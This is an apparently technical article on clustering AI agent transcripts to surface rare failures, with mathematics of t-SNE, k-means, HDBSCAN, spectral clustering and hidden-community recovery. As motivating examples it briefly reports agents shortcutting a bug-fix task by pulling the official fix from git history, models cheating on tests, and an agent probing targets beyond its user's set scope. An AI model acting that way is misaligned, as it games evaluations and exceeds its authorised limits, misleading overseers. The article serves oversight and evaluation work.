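# Finding rare behaviours by clustering AI agent logs

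## How agent transcripts are turned into clusters

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by repeatedly calling a tool, getting the result and choosing the next step. A transcript is the full record of one run, including the instructions, the agent's messages, the tool calls and their results. An action is one step of a transcript, usually a tool call with its result. Developers and evaluators collect thousands of transcripts, and clustering is one way to get an overview of them. Software groups similar transcripts or actions, and a person reads a few from each group instead of reading everything.

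Researchers can rarely read every transcript. In the case study in the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, agents built on nine models worked on 71 hacking challenges and produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. The pass rate is easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that couldn't solve a task from one that refused to try or one that ran into a bug in the test.

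### Looking without knowing what for

Most transcript analysis starts from a behaviour or problem that already has a name. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) sorts the field by the analyst's goal, which may be to find anomalies in execution, find the causes of failures, or assess a run's quality or trustworthiness. The usual tool is a scanner, the term *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses for any automated detector, from a keyword search to a language model that answers a question about each transcript. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses such tools to catch models cheating on tests, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

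Scanners miss some cases even when the target is known. Dubois and colleagues searched hacking transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed some clear refusals because models word refusals in many ways.

The problem is worse when nobody knows what to look for. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) describe an agent that was supposed to fix a software bug but ran `git log` and pulled the official fix from the project's history. They showed this action to a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked it to look for anything suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", but flagged it immediately once they had described the exploit.

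Clustering is an attempt to do that first bit of thinking from the data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, partly to find what the paper calls "unknown unknowns". *Taxi* (2026) gives an example from agents, in which one cluster consisted of steps that all looked like failed searches. On inspection, a search tool was silently treating regular expressions (patterns that stand for many possible strings) as non-matches, so the agent got "no matches found" for searches that should have worked. Grouping the steps makes such a bug easier to notice, because each step alone looks like an ordinary search that found nothing.

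Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts, and 20 of them share a failure nobody knows about. The developer has no scanner for it, and it may not have changed the pass rate. These 20 transcripts are a rare group because they share a behaviour, whereas a one-off is a single odd item that resembles nothing else in the log. A group this small is realistic. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), runs across 347 generated test environments produced 1,244 explained failures and 536 descriptions of failure modes, or about 2.3 failures per description.

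### From text to numbers

The first decision is what to count as one item for clustering. Tamkin and colleagues treat a whole conversation as one item, while Zhong and colleagues split every transcript into its actions. Dubois and colleagues, who call the splitting "chunking", point out that the right item size depends on the signal. A tool timeout shows up in a single call, but an agent's self-contradiction shows up over a whole conversation.

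Next, a language model writes a short summary of each item. Without this step, actions tend to group by project, such as by code library, when the analyst cares about what the agent was doing. Zhong and colleagues ask for two lines of about ten words each, one on what the agent did and one on why, with no file or library names. A command that prints lines 360 to 380 of some file becomes "Read a range of lines from a source file", plus a line on the motive. Their prompt also rules out rare nouns from the tool output, because those create spurious clusters. That is sensible, but such a prompt may also remove the odd detail that would have tied the 20 transcripts together.

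A text embedder then turns each summary into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar summaries get embeddings that are close together. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) uses an OpenAI model that outputs 1,536 numbers per summary, and Zhong and colleagues use a Google model that outputs 3,072.

### Fewer dimensions

Many pipelines reduce these long lists to a few dimensions, either to draw a map or to make clustering easier. The two purposes can require different projections. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used a 2-dimensional projection for the map and a separate 10-dimensional one for clustering, because the 10-dimensional one kept more of the original structure and gave more accurate clusters. Both were made with UMAP, which, like the older t-SNE, is designed to keep near neighbours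 close together.

t-SNE, as van der Maaten and Hinton define it in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), begins with neighbour weights. For items i and j with embeddings xᵢ and xⱼ, the weight p(j|i) is proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²), and the weights around each item sum to 1. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of items gives a single weight pᵢⱼ per pair. On the map, where the items sit at positions yᵢ and yⱼ, the matching weight qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). The algorithm starts from random positions and moves the points so as to reduce the mismatch Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

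That penalty is much larger for separating true neighbours than for placing dissimilar points side by side, so two groups that touch on the map may be unrelated.

The user also sets a perplexity, roughly the effective number of neighbours per item, typically between 5 and 50. Each of the 20 transcripts has only 19 others in its group, so at a perplexity of 30 the width σᵢ has to grow until some of the weight falls on transcripts outside the group. If the group is tight, that weight can be small and the 20 may still appear as a separate group on the map, but a looser group will move towards the points around it.

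### Three ways to draw the groups

Some teams pick out isolated groups on the map by eye. Others run a clustering algorithm, and the choice of algorithm matters when a behaviour appears in only 20 of 10,000 items.

k-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It looks for k centres that make the total squared distance from each item to its nearest centre as small as possible. Finding the true optimum is computationally intractable in general, so in practice programs use Lloyd's algorithm: guess the centres, assign each item to the closest one, move each centre to the average of its items, and repeat until nothing changes.

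The clustering objective is a sum over items, so small groups have little effect on it. Splitting a cluster into parts of size a and b, whose averages lie a distance d apart, lowers the objective by ab/(a + b) × d². If a cluster contains 20 rare transcripts and 980 ordinary ones, giving the rare ones their own centre lowers it by 19.6 d². Splitting 1,000 ordinary transcripts into equal halves lowers it by 250 d². The rare group's average therefore has to lie about 3.6 times as far from the average of its neighbours as the averages of the two ordinary halves lie from each other before separating the rare group lowers the objective more. Using more clusters helps, and the method in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* deliberately starts with more than the data should contain.

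HDBSCAN looks for dense regions and doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (Malzer and Baum, 2019) describes how it works. The algorithm stretches the distances around items in sparse areas, links all the items into a tree, and then removes the links from longest to shortest. Each removal splits a cluster in two. If both parts reach a minimum size, they become new clusters. If one part is too small, its items become noise and the other part remains the same cluster. The default rule then selects the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities, adding up the persistence of all their members.

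A group smaller than the minimum size cannot become a cluster, however tight it is. The pipeline in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which clusters the self-descriptions of AI agents, sets the minimum to 35, which rules out a group of 20. A low minimum can break large groups into many small clusters. Malzer and Baum clustered about 2,800 pick-up and drop-off points of a ride-sharing service, where even groups of four or five points were of interest. With a minimum of 4, HDBSCAN found those groups, but it also split the dense area around the train station into many tiny clusters. Raising the minimum would fix the station but lose the small groups or merge them with others some distance away.

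Spectral clustering works on a similarity graph, a network whose nodes are the items and whose weighted edges say how alike they are. The recipe, as von Luxburg explains it in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), needs three matrices. The similarity matrix W has one row and one column per item, and its entry wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between i and j (zero if there is none). The degree matrix D has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, where entry dᵢ is the sum of all edge weights at item i. From these comes the normalised graph Laplacian, with I for the identity matrix:

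L = I − D^(-1/2) W D^(-1/2)

Why this matrix? For any vector f that assigns a number to each item,

fᵀLf = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ/√dᵢ − fⱼ/√dⱼ)²

The sum stays small when strongly linked items get nearly the same number, after the division by √d. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are the unit-length vectors, each at right angles to the ones before it, that keep this sum lowest. They are nearly flat inside tightly linked parts of the graph and change mostly across weak links, so they mark where the graph almost falls apart. In the version by Ng, Jordan and Weiss, the remaining steps are short:

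1. Compute the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
2. Write them side by side as columns, so that row i holds k new coordinates for item i.
3. Rescale each row to length 1.
4. Run k-means on the rows.

The extra steps in spectral clustering help when groups have irregular shapes. Tremblay and Loukas (2019), in *Approximating Spectral Clustering via Sampling*, use an example of 500 points in two interlocking crescents. Spectral clustering recovers both crescents, but plain k-means with two centres cannot, because it can only divide the plane along a straight line and no straight line separates them.

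The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of disconnected pieces of the graph, whatever their size, so in the ideal case even a rare group can be separated. If the 20 transcripts formed one connected piece with no edges to the other 9,980, they would add one zero eigenvalue. With k equal to the number of pieces, step 3 would put all 20 on a single point, at right angles to every other piece. Real logs don't separate so cleanly, and once a few edges connect the 20 to the rest, their eigenvector may not be among the first k.

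### Labels, and somebody to read them

Clustering produces lists of items without descriptions, so a language model usually describes each cluster from a handful of its members. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write clinical notes, the model gets the 20 members closest to the middle of the cluster. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* uses ten random members and ten non-members for contrast, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes a similar mix in Clio. An analyst then reads the descriptions, opens the clusters that look odd, and goes back to the raw transcripts.

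Much of what a cluster contains becomes clear only in the last step, when somebody opens it. Nothing about the *Taxi* cluster suggested regular expressions until then. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* notes that some behaviours are anomalous only relative to the task. In another *Taxi* cluster, an agent investigated targets outside the scope its user had set, and such steps can look like ordinary work to someone who hasn't seen the user's instructions.

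### Which steps depend on the sample

Some of these steps learn from the log and others don't.

| Step | Does the result for one item depend on the other items? |
|---|---|
| Split | No |
| Summarise, one item at a time | No |
| Embed with a pretrained model | No |
| Project with t-SNE or UMAP | Yes |
| Compute eigenvectors | Yes |
| Find cluster centres or dense regions | Yes |
| Label | Yes, through the choice of members |

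A pretrained embedder gives a summary the same numbers however many transcripts the log holds, unless someone has trained it further on that log. An item's position on a t-SNE map, however, depends on the other items in the log. Van der Maaten and Hinton say the aim is to see the structure in the data at hand, not to generalise to new data. Gisbrecht, Schulz and Hammer developed a variant called kernel t-SNE because the standard method has no explicit rule for placing a new item. Tremblay and Loukas also call spectral clustering transductive, meaning that it sorts the points it was given and extending the result to others takes extra work.

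If the 20 transcripts are missing when the developer fits the map, their embeddings don't change and can be computed later, and they will be just as close together. The omission affects the fitted steps, whose eigenvectors and centres are computed without those transcripts. This matters when a log is too big to process whole and a team computes the map from a sample (the landmarks), then places everything else by a rule (an out-of-sample extension). In their tests, Zhong and colleagues kept the summaries and embeddings fixed, but drew a new half of the data and fitted a new t-SNE map for each repetition.

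### Three ways to lose the 20

A rare group can be in the data without forming its own cluster. The summaries may have omitted the details that distinguish it, k-means may have placed its centres elsewhere because that reduced the total squared distance more, or HDBSCAN may have labelled the group as noise. Collecting more ordinary transcripts doesn't help with this.

A rare behaviour can also be missing from the sample. A random draw of 1,000 from the 10,000 transcripts contains, on average, two of the 20 that show the behaviour, and about 12% of the time it contains none. Reductions of this size are common. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) collected 345,667 transcripts and analysed 27,803 after quality filters and stratified sampling, which also removed every combination of model, task and tool setup with fewer than ten transcripts. Sampling evenly at that rate would leave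 one or two of the 20 on average. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to oversample underrepresented categories when they choose transcripts to read. This is good advice for known categories, but evaluators can't follow it directly for a behaviour nobody has thought of yet.

Finally, the pipeline can discard a group that the algorithm has found. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) groups failed runs and drops any group with fewer than three members. Clio keeps a cluster only if it meets minimum numbers of conversations and separate accounts, to protect privacy. A cluster that is kept may still go unread, or have a label that doesn't indicate what it contains.

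These losses combine. If the 20 end up in a cluster of 400 and the labelling model gets ten random members, it has a roughly 60% chance of getting none of the 20. The draw of 1,000 contains only two on average, which is below even a minimum of three.

### Rare by what count?

The 20 affected transcripts are 0.2% of the log, but the failure can make up a smaller share of the actions. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), transcripts average 28 steps on SWE-bench (software bugs), 33 on TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and 10 on BixBench (science), and the longest have 200. At 30 actions each, the 10,000 transcripts contain 300,000 actions. If the failure appears in one action per affected transcript, it makes up one action in 15,000. If the agent repeats it ten times per transcript, it makes up one action in 1,500, and the 200 failed actions exceed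 a minimum cluster size of 35. Splitting transcripts into actions can therefore reduce a failure's share of the data while raising its count, and HDBSCAN's minimum applies to the count. Splitting can also make a problem look widespread when it comes from a single transcript with 40 identical retries.

Published rates differ in which of these denominators they use. The AI Security Institute reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and that several agents gave up on difficult tasks in about 30% of their messages. These two percentages can't be compared because they have different denominators. In one of the Hodoscope tests, git log calls made up 79 of 4,006 actions, or 2%, and formed a cluster that was easy to spot on the map. Zhong and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour confined to a single run might not form a visible cluster.

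Users are a third unit for counting failures. If the 20 transcripts come from 20 of 500 customers, the failure has affected 4% of customers. If they all come from one customer, a rule like Clio's minimum number of accounts would delete the cluster, even if the algorithm had separated it perfectly.

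## Theory: when spectral clustering can separate a small group

Spectral clustering may fail to separate the 20 transcripts from the rest even if all 10,000 are in the similarity graph and the summaries kept the detail that the 20 have in common. Mathematicians understand why fairly well for idealised graphs, but less well for graphs built from text embeddings.

### A group with no links to the rest

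A disconnected group of any size gets its own zero eigenvalue, because the sum fᵀLf is zero whenever fᵢ/√dᵢ is constant within each connected piece. For example, this is true of the vector whose entries are √dᵢ for each of the 20 members and zero for all other transcripts.

Even in this case, the small group may not be separated, because the zero eigenvalues are all equal and so don't rank the pieces. Von Luxburg points out that the software returns some set of perpendicular vectors that span the right space, and these needn't be the vectors that mark single pieces. This does no harm if the analyst keeps as many vectors as there are pieces. But if the graph has split into 300 pieces and the analyst keeps 10 vectors, whether the 20 end up apart depends on implementation details.

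Von Luxburg therefore advises making the graph connected, or nearly so, unless the analyst is sure that its disconnected pieces are the right clusters. This is reasonable advice for finding large clusters, but for a rare group it means adding links until the group is no longer separate.

### Groups smaller than the neighbour count

The usual way to build the graph, and the one von Luxburg recommends trying first, is to link each item to its k most similar items. If k is 15 and a group has 8 members, each member has only 7 others to link to, so at least 8 of its 15 neighbours are outsiders, however similar the members are to each other. The group then has at most 28 internal links and at least 64 external ones.

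A random walk on the graph gives a convenient measure of how attached a group is. At each step the walker follows one of the current item's links, with probability proportional to the link's weight. A walker somewhere in the group (at each member in proportion to its degree) leaves in the next step with probability

(total weight of the links that leave the group) / (sum of the members' degrees)

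For the group of 8, with all links weighted equally, the leaving probability is at least 64/120, or 53%, which is far from the ideal of zero. For a weakly attached group, the leaving probability roughly equals the eigenvalue the group contributes.

At k = 15, the nearest neighbours of every member of a group of 20 can all be inside the group. At k = 30 they can't, because each member has only 19 others in the group, so at least 11 of its neighbours are outside. Even at k = 15 the group may not be separate, because the standard construction links two items if either is among the other's k nearest neighbours. An outsider with no close neighbours may have members of the group among its 15 nearest, which would link it to the group.

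Weighting links by distance can greatly reduce this problem. Suppose a link's weight falls with distance as exp(−distance²/2σ²), the group's members lie σ apart, and their outside neighbours lie 3σ away. An internal link then has a weight of 0.61 and an external one 0.011, which cuts the leaving probability of the group of 8 from 53% to about 2%. If the outside neighbours lie only 2σ away, the probability is 20%. So the neighbour count matters most when the analyst uses unweighted links or the group isn't much tighter than its surroundings.

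Another remedy is the mutual neighbour graph, which keeps a link only if each item is among the other's nearest neighbours. Outsiders in a dense region have 15 neighbours closer than the group's members, so the group's links to them disappear. Von Luxburg considers this graph particularly suitable for clusters of different densities, but gives no rule of thumb for choosing k. The graph also has far fewer links overall, and one-offs with no mutual neighbours become isolated nodes, so the graph again splits into too many pieces.

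### When the background comes first

If the 20 transcripts have 15 links each in total, their degrees add up to 300, and 12 links to outsiders give a leaving probability of 12/300, or 0.04. The group is well separated by ordinary standards, but its eigenvector may not be among the first few, because that also depends on the other 9,980 transcripts.

Suppose the ordinary transcripts form a long, thin cloud, perhaps because runs vary gradually from mostly reading code to mostly running tests. Such a cloud has its own small eigenvalues, even though it contains no clusters. Their eigenvectors are waves along its length, and the eigenvalues grow with the square of the number of half-waves: 0.002, 0.008, 0.018, 0.032, 0.050 and so on. The group's eigenvalue, 0.04, comes fifth. If an analyst keeps four non-trivial eigenvectors (the first, with eigenvalue zero, carries no information in a connected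 graph), all four describe the cloud, and the group's eigenvector is left out. In those four coordinates, the group's 20 transcripts overlap with the ordinary transcripts they are linked to.

The eigengap heuristic, the common rule for choosing the number of eigenvectors, doesn't help here. It stops where the eigenvalues jump. In the example, the jump to 0.032 is 0.014, while the jumps just before and after the group's eigenvalue are only 0.008 and 0.010, so the heuristic gives no reason to stop right after the group.

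Nadler and Galun (2006), in *Fundamental Limitations of Spectral Clustering*, explain the order of the eigenvectors by the speed of the random walk. An eigenvalue of 0.002 corresponds to a process that takes about 1/0.002 = 500 steps to even out. The first eigenvectors describe the slowest processes, and crossing a large cloud is slow. In the example, four processes within the cloud take between 31 and 500 steps, while escaping from the small group takes only 25.

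They tested this with 1,000 points from three round clouds of equal weight, one with four times the spread of the other two. The second eigenvector separated the wide cloud from the two narrow ones. The third and fourth described variation within the wide cloud, and only the fifth separated the two narrow clouds from each other. Standard spectral clustering with three eigenvectors failed at every similarity width σ they tried.

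A method that adapts σ to the local density solved this example, but it failed when the wide cloud held 80% of the points and was about as dense as the narrow ones. The second case is probably closer to an agent log, where the ordinary behaviour is both the most common and densely packed. Even in that case, each narrow cloud held 10% of the points, which is 50 times the share of the 20 transcripts.

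Spectral clustering can also fail when the groups are the same size. In another example from the same paper, a small ball and a long thin strip each held half of the points and overlapped slightly. The algorithm cut the strip in two instead of separating it from the ball. It minimises the weight of the links it cuts, adjusted for the sizes of both sides, and cutting across a strip 0.05 wide breaks fewer links than cutting along where the ball and strip meet.

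Keeping more eigenvectors does not necessarily help. Nadler and Galun tried k-means on five and found the results unsatisfactory. The additional coordinates also spread out the ordinary items, which gives k-means more ways to reduce its total squared distance by splitting those items into separate clusters.

Cheng and Mishne (2018), in *Spectral Embedding Norm*, use many eigenvectors but don't cluster on them. Their example has 5,000 points, 1% of them in a small cluster near a ring-shaped background. They removed the links between the cluster and the background, then restored them gradually. The second eigenvector stopped identifying the cluster once the links were back to about 1% of their full strength. When eigenvalues came close to each other, their eigenvectors also changed abruptly, so choosing a single good eigenvector would have been unreliable.

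Instead they give each item x the score

S(x) = ψ₁(x)² + ψ₂(x)² + … + ψₘ(x)²

where ψ₁ to ψₘ are the first m eigenvectors in the random-walk version of the Laplacian. All eigenvectors have the same total length, so one that is concentrated on a few items must have large values there. With equal degrees, an eigenvector concentrated on the 20 adds 1/20 to each member's score (in units of one over the degree), whereas one spread over the background adds only 1/9,980 to each ordinary item. With 40 eigenvectors, one of them on the group, members score 0.05 and ordinary items about 0.004. In the ring example a sum over 40 eigenvectors separated the cluster at every link strength.

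Their theorem guarantees that some cutoff on S separates the group from the background, under these conditions:

- With the links between group and background removed, the group's eigenvector is among the first m, and the background's eigenvectors are spread fairly evenly over it.
- m isn't too large for the group's share of the data. For 20 in 10,000 the limit is about 500 if all items have the same degree, and about 50 if the degrees vary tenfold.
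- There is a gap between the first m eigenvalues and the rest.
- The links between group and background are very weak in total.

With a gap parameter of 0.1 and otherwise favourable values, the last condition limits the total weight of these links to about 0.5% of one item's degree. The 12 links in the example total 80%, so the theorem doesn't cover this group, even though it is well separated. Cheng and Mishne think the condition is far stricter than necessary, and their score worked on data that violated it.

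Their image test gives an idea of how far down the list useful eigenvectors can be. About 1% of the 4,096 patches of a striped picture contained an anomaly. The first 100 eigenvectors mostly described the stripes, so keeping only ten would have missed the anomaly. The best result, an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 85%, came from summing 229 eigenvectors.

The test set its cutoff using the true share of anomalies, which nobody knows for an unknown failure. An analyst could instead rank the transcripts by S and read from the top. However, tightly linked pairs of odd transcripts would rank above the 20, because their eigenvectors are concentrated on even fewer items.

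### Random links

Random links, like structure in the background, make a small group harder to separate. Theorists usually study them in the stochastic block model. In its simplest form, each item belongs to one group, and any two items are linked independently with probability p if they are in the same group and a smaller probability q if they are not. The task is to recover the groups from the links alone.

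In a graph of n items containing one group of s items, let p be the probability of a link between two group members and q the probability for any other pair. The group adds a signal of about s(p − q) to the matrix of links, which is the number of links a member has within the group beyond what chance would give. Chance also produces patterns, but because the random links are independent, they partly cancel, and their combined effect grows only like √(nq(1 − q)). In the limit of large graphs, the group gets its own eigenvector when the signal exceeds this noise level.

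The table has the numbers for n = 10,000, p = 0.5 and a group of 20. The last column is the group size at which signal and noise are equal.

| q | Average links from a member to outsiders | Signal | Noise | Break-even group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 499 | 9.0 | 21.8 | 48 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 6 |

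Spectral clustering can separate the group of 20 at q = 0.005 but not at q = 0.05. The signal hardly changes between these rows, so nearly all of the improvement comes from removing random links. These results are asymptotic approximations, and chance can affect the outcome for a group as small as 20, so near q = 0.01 the method could succeed or fail.

*Recovering a Hidden Community Beyond the Kesten-Stigum Threshold* (2015) gives a precise condition for one hidden group. It uses the ratio s²(p − q)²/((n − s)q), which is nearly the square of signal over noise. The paper considers linear message passing, a standard spectral-type algorithm that repeatedly adds up scores from each item's neighbours. When the ratio is at or below 1, this algorithm does no better than random guessing in the limit. For the group of 20, the ratio is 0.16 at q = 0.05 and 1.96 at q = 0.005.

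At q = 0.005, a member has about 9.5 links inside the group and 50 outside, so a random walk leaves the group with a probability of 84% per step. This group is still visible, whereas a group with a leaving probability of only 4% was not visible against the elongated background. They differ because the block model's outside links go to random places and its background has no structure of its own. The outside neighbours of a real group of transcripts tend to resemble each other, so a high leaving probability is more worrying there.

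Is the group at q = 0.05 really lost, or only lost to spectral methods? *Information Limits for Recovering a Hidden Community* (2015) gives a condition for when any method at all could recover most of a hidden group, including methods that would take forever. It uses the divergence

D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

which measures how much one pair of items reveals about whether it belongs to the group. In the limit, with p/q and (1 − p)/(1 − q) staying within fixed bounds and sD growing without bound, recovery is possible if sD/log(n/s) stays above 2 and impossible if it falls below 2. For the group at q = 0.05 the value is about 2.7. If the limit is a fair guide at this size, the links do contain enough information to find most of the 20, but an exhaustive search would have to compare about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible groups.

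### The square-root barrier

For fixed p and q, the noise grows with √n and the signal with s, so spectral methods need groups of size at least proportional to √n. For a log with n = 10,000, √n is 100. Many other clustering guarantees require the same of every cluster in the graph, often with extra logarithmic factors. In *Breaking the Small Cluster Barrier of Graph Clustering*, Ailon, Chen and Xu (2013) called this the "small cluster barrier" and pointed out the odd result that if even one cluster is tiny, the guarantee fails for all the large ones.

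The planted clique conjecture suggests that no fast algorithm can do much better when p and q are fixed. It concerns a random graph in which each pair of items is linked with probability ½, except that t chosen items are all linked to each other. According to the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can find these t items if t is at least 3 log n but grows more slowly than √n. Mukherjee, Peng and Zhang (2022), in *Recovering Unbalanced Communities in the Stochastic Block Model*, note that this is a special case of the block model, with p = 1, q = ½ and every other item in its own group. An algorithm that found much smaller groups for all fixed p and q would therefore refute the conjecture. However, the conjecture is unproved, and it applies to graphs in which each item is linked to a fixed fraction of all others. A graph with 15 neighbours per item is much sparser.

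High density can also make up for small size. In *Relative Density and Exact Recovery in Heterogeneous Stochastic Block Models*, Jalali, Han and colleagues (2018) let each group have its own size and link probability. Recovery of group k then depends on its relative density, nₖ(pₖ − q), which is the same product as the signal above. They show that an efficient algorithm can exactly recover groups as small as about √(log n), provided that there are only a few of them, that sizes vary widely, and that smaller groups are denser. Near-identical failures might come close to meeting these conditions. But p can't exceed 1, which limits how much density can help. At q = 0.05, 20 transcripts that are all linked to each other have a signal of only 19, below the noise of 21.8.

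### Removing the large clusters first

Noise grows with the number of items in the graph, so another option is to find the large clusters, delete them and cluster the remaining items again. Ailon and colleagues call this peeling. At q = 0.05, the group of 20 needs a graph of fewer than about 1,700 items, which means removing at least 8,300 of the ordinary transcripts first.

Their method recovers the large clusters by convex optimisation (minimising a function whose local minima are all global). The guarantee requires a gap in the cluster sizes, meaning that for some threshold, every cluster is either above it or smaller than it by a factor of order log²n. For peeling to recover nearly all items, the number of clusters must also be below roughly log n/log log n.

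Mukherjee and colleagues remove the requirement for a gap. In outline, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the items at random into several parts, so that later steps can use links that earlier steps haven't looked at.
2. Project the items onto the leading singular vectors of the link matrix between two of the parts.
3. Pick an item at random and collect the items that land near it. For a good pick, this rough set has at least ten times as many members from one large cluster as from any other.
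4. Count every remaining item's links to the rough set, and use the count to decide whether the item belongs to the large cluster.
5. Check the result, delete the cluster, and repeat on what is left.

The theorem applies when the largest cluster has at least 2¹³ × √(p(1 − q)n) × log n/(p − q) items and links aren't too rare (roughly, at least log n per item). The algorithm then recovers a cluster at least a seventh that size exactly, with probability 1 − 1/n². For n = 10,000, p = 0.5 and q = 0.005, the required size is about 11 million, a thousand times the number of items in the log. With these probabilities, even a single cluster containing every item would meet the condition only if the graph had tens of billions of items. Mukherjee and colleagues say they didn't try to reduce the constant, so the theorem is better evidence that the approach can work than of the conditions under which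 it does.

In their tests, the algorithm worked on much smaller clusters. One graph had a cluster of 12,000 items and three of 100, with p = 0.85 and q = 0.15. The algorithm recovered all four, although 100 is less than the square root of 12,300 (about 111). Each small cluster's signal was already above the noise, at 70 against about 40, before the large cluster was removed. Removing it lowered the noise to about 6.

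A graph of 1,100 items, with clusters of 800, 200, 80 and 20, is closer to the problem of the 20 transcripts. On that graph, the method of Ailon and colleagues recovered all four clusters, while the newer algorithm recovered only the largest. The newer algorithm did better on 750 items in clusters of 500, 150, 70 and 30, where it recovered the largest cluster correctly and the older method returned only part of the second-largest.

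Peeling may not work on an agent log. Both methods need to know p and q, which an analyst would have to estimate. They also need large clusters to remove, and the 9,980 ordinary transcripts may not form clear clusters. A mistake in an early round is also permanent. If the first round removes a large "agent searches for a file" cluster that includes the 20 silent search failures, later rounds can't find them.

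### Counting common neighbours

Eigenvectors combine information from the whole graph, which is why noise from 9,980 other items matters so much. Gösgens and Dreveton (2025), in *Recovering Small Communities in the Planted Partition Model*, study a rule that uses only each link's immediate surroundings. It keeps a link if the two items it connects share at least two neighbours, deletes all other links, and returns the remaining connected pieces as groups. It does not require p, q or the number of groups as inputs.

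With high probability, the rule never merges items from different groups if links between groups are so sparse that two such items almost never have both a link and two common neighbours. Formally, q must shrink faster than n^(−4/5), and n²q³p² times the average squared size of a randomly chosen item's group must tend to zero.

Whether spectral clustering keeps a group whole depends on p. If the entire graph consists of groups of size s, with q of order 1/n and s well below √n, exact recovery requires s ≥ log n + 3 log log n and p ≥ √((log n + 3 log s)/s). For n = 10,000, √n is 100 and the minimum group size is about 16. Groups of 20 are large enough, but p must be at least 0.95. If there is only a fixed number of groups and all other nodes are ungrouped, p = 0.67 is enough for groups of 20.

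The guarantee does not cover the example with p = 0.5, where the rule's performance depends on q. At q = 0.0005, where each member has about 5 links to outsiders, the rule keeps roughly 96% of the group's internal links and is expected to keep fewer than one false link in the whole graph. At q = 0.005, it keeps about 6,600 false links among 10,000 items, enough to join much of the graph into one giant piece. Requiring four common neighbours instead of two would leave about 33 false links and still keep around 70% of the internal ones. Gösgens and Dreveton suggest varying the threshold but prove no results about doing so.

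In the simulations, every item belonged to a group of about 20 and had an average of five links inside the group and five outside it. On small graphs, two widely used methods did better than the rule: the Louvain algorithm, which greedily searches for unusually dense groups, and a Bayesian version of the block model. As the graphs grew, the rule stayed accurate while the other two methods became less accurate. However, these tests contain no large background group, and the theory largely excludes one. When p is fixed and q is of order 1/n, the theory requires the average squared group size to be small compared with n. In a log of 10,000 items where half form a single cluster, that average is at least 12.5 million.

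### Links between transcripts are not independent

The block-model results all assume that links are drawn independently. In a transcript graph, links depend on each other because they come from distances between embeddings. If transcript A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

This undermines the common-neighbour rule most directly. In a random graph with 15 links per item and 10,000 items, two items have on average about 0.02 neighbours in common. If the items are instead spread evenly over a flat surface and each links to the 15 or so items within a fixed distance, two linked items share about eight. Almost every link in an ordinary region would then pass the test, and a rare group with a few links to that region could easily merge with it. Gösgens and Dreveton acknowledge that graphs with geometry have many more triangles, and leave small groups in such graphs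 to future work.

Dependence also changes the noise, which grows only with √n because independent errors cancel. Errors in transcript similarity often don't cancel. Suppose the same boilerplate error message appears in 500 unrelated transcripts and their summaries, and raises the chance of a link between any two of them by 0.05. That produces a signal of 500 × 0.05 = 25, well above the 9.9 of the actual failure, so the boilerplate gets the earlier eigenvector.

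Neighbour graphs, however, are sparse. At 15 links per item, the random noise would be only about 4, and the group of 20 would be easy to detect according to the table. But the block model is probably too optimistic for these graphs, because it omits the smooth variation and shared wording that take up the first eigenvectors.

The results on eigenvector order fit transcripts better. Nadler and Galun assume points drawn from a smooth density, with the number of points growing and the similarity width shrinking. Embeddings are at least points in a space too. Cheng and Mishne's theorem does not depend on how the links arose, so an analyst could in principle check its conditions on a real similarity matrix, but would already have to know which transcripts belong to the group.

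## Theory: what happens to a group that was not sampled

The results so far assume that every item is in the similarity graph. For 10,000 transcripts that means about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle, but splitting the transcripts into 300,000 actions gives 45 billion. The usual shortcut is to fit the map on a sample of items, called landmarks, and extend it to the rest. A rare group can then disappear because none of its members are landmarks.

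### How often a random sample misses the group

If the sample contains a fraction f of the log, it misses all 20 members of the group with a probability of about (1 − f)²⁰.

| Sample | Members expected | Chance of none | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 82% | below 0.001% |
| 5% | 1 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2 | 12% | 4% |
| 20% | 4 | 1% | 37% |
| 40% | 8 | below 0.01% | 95% |

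A sample is much more likely to include one member of a group than enough members to be recognisable as a group. In the block model from the previous section, sampling shrinks the group's signal in proportion to f but the noise only in proportion to √f. At q = 0.005, a 10% sample with two members has a signal of about 1 and noise of 2.2, while the full log has a signal of 9.9 and noise of 7.1.

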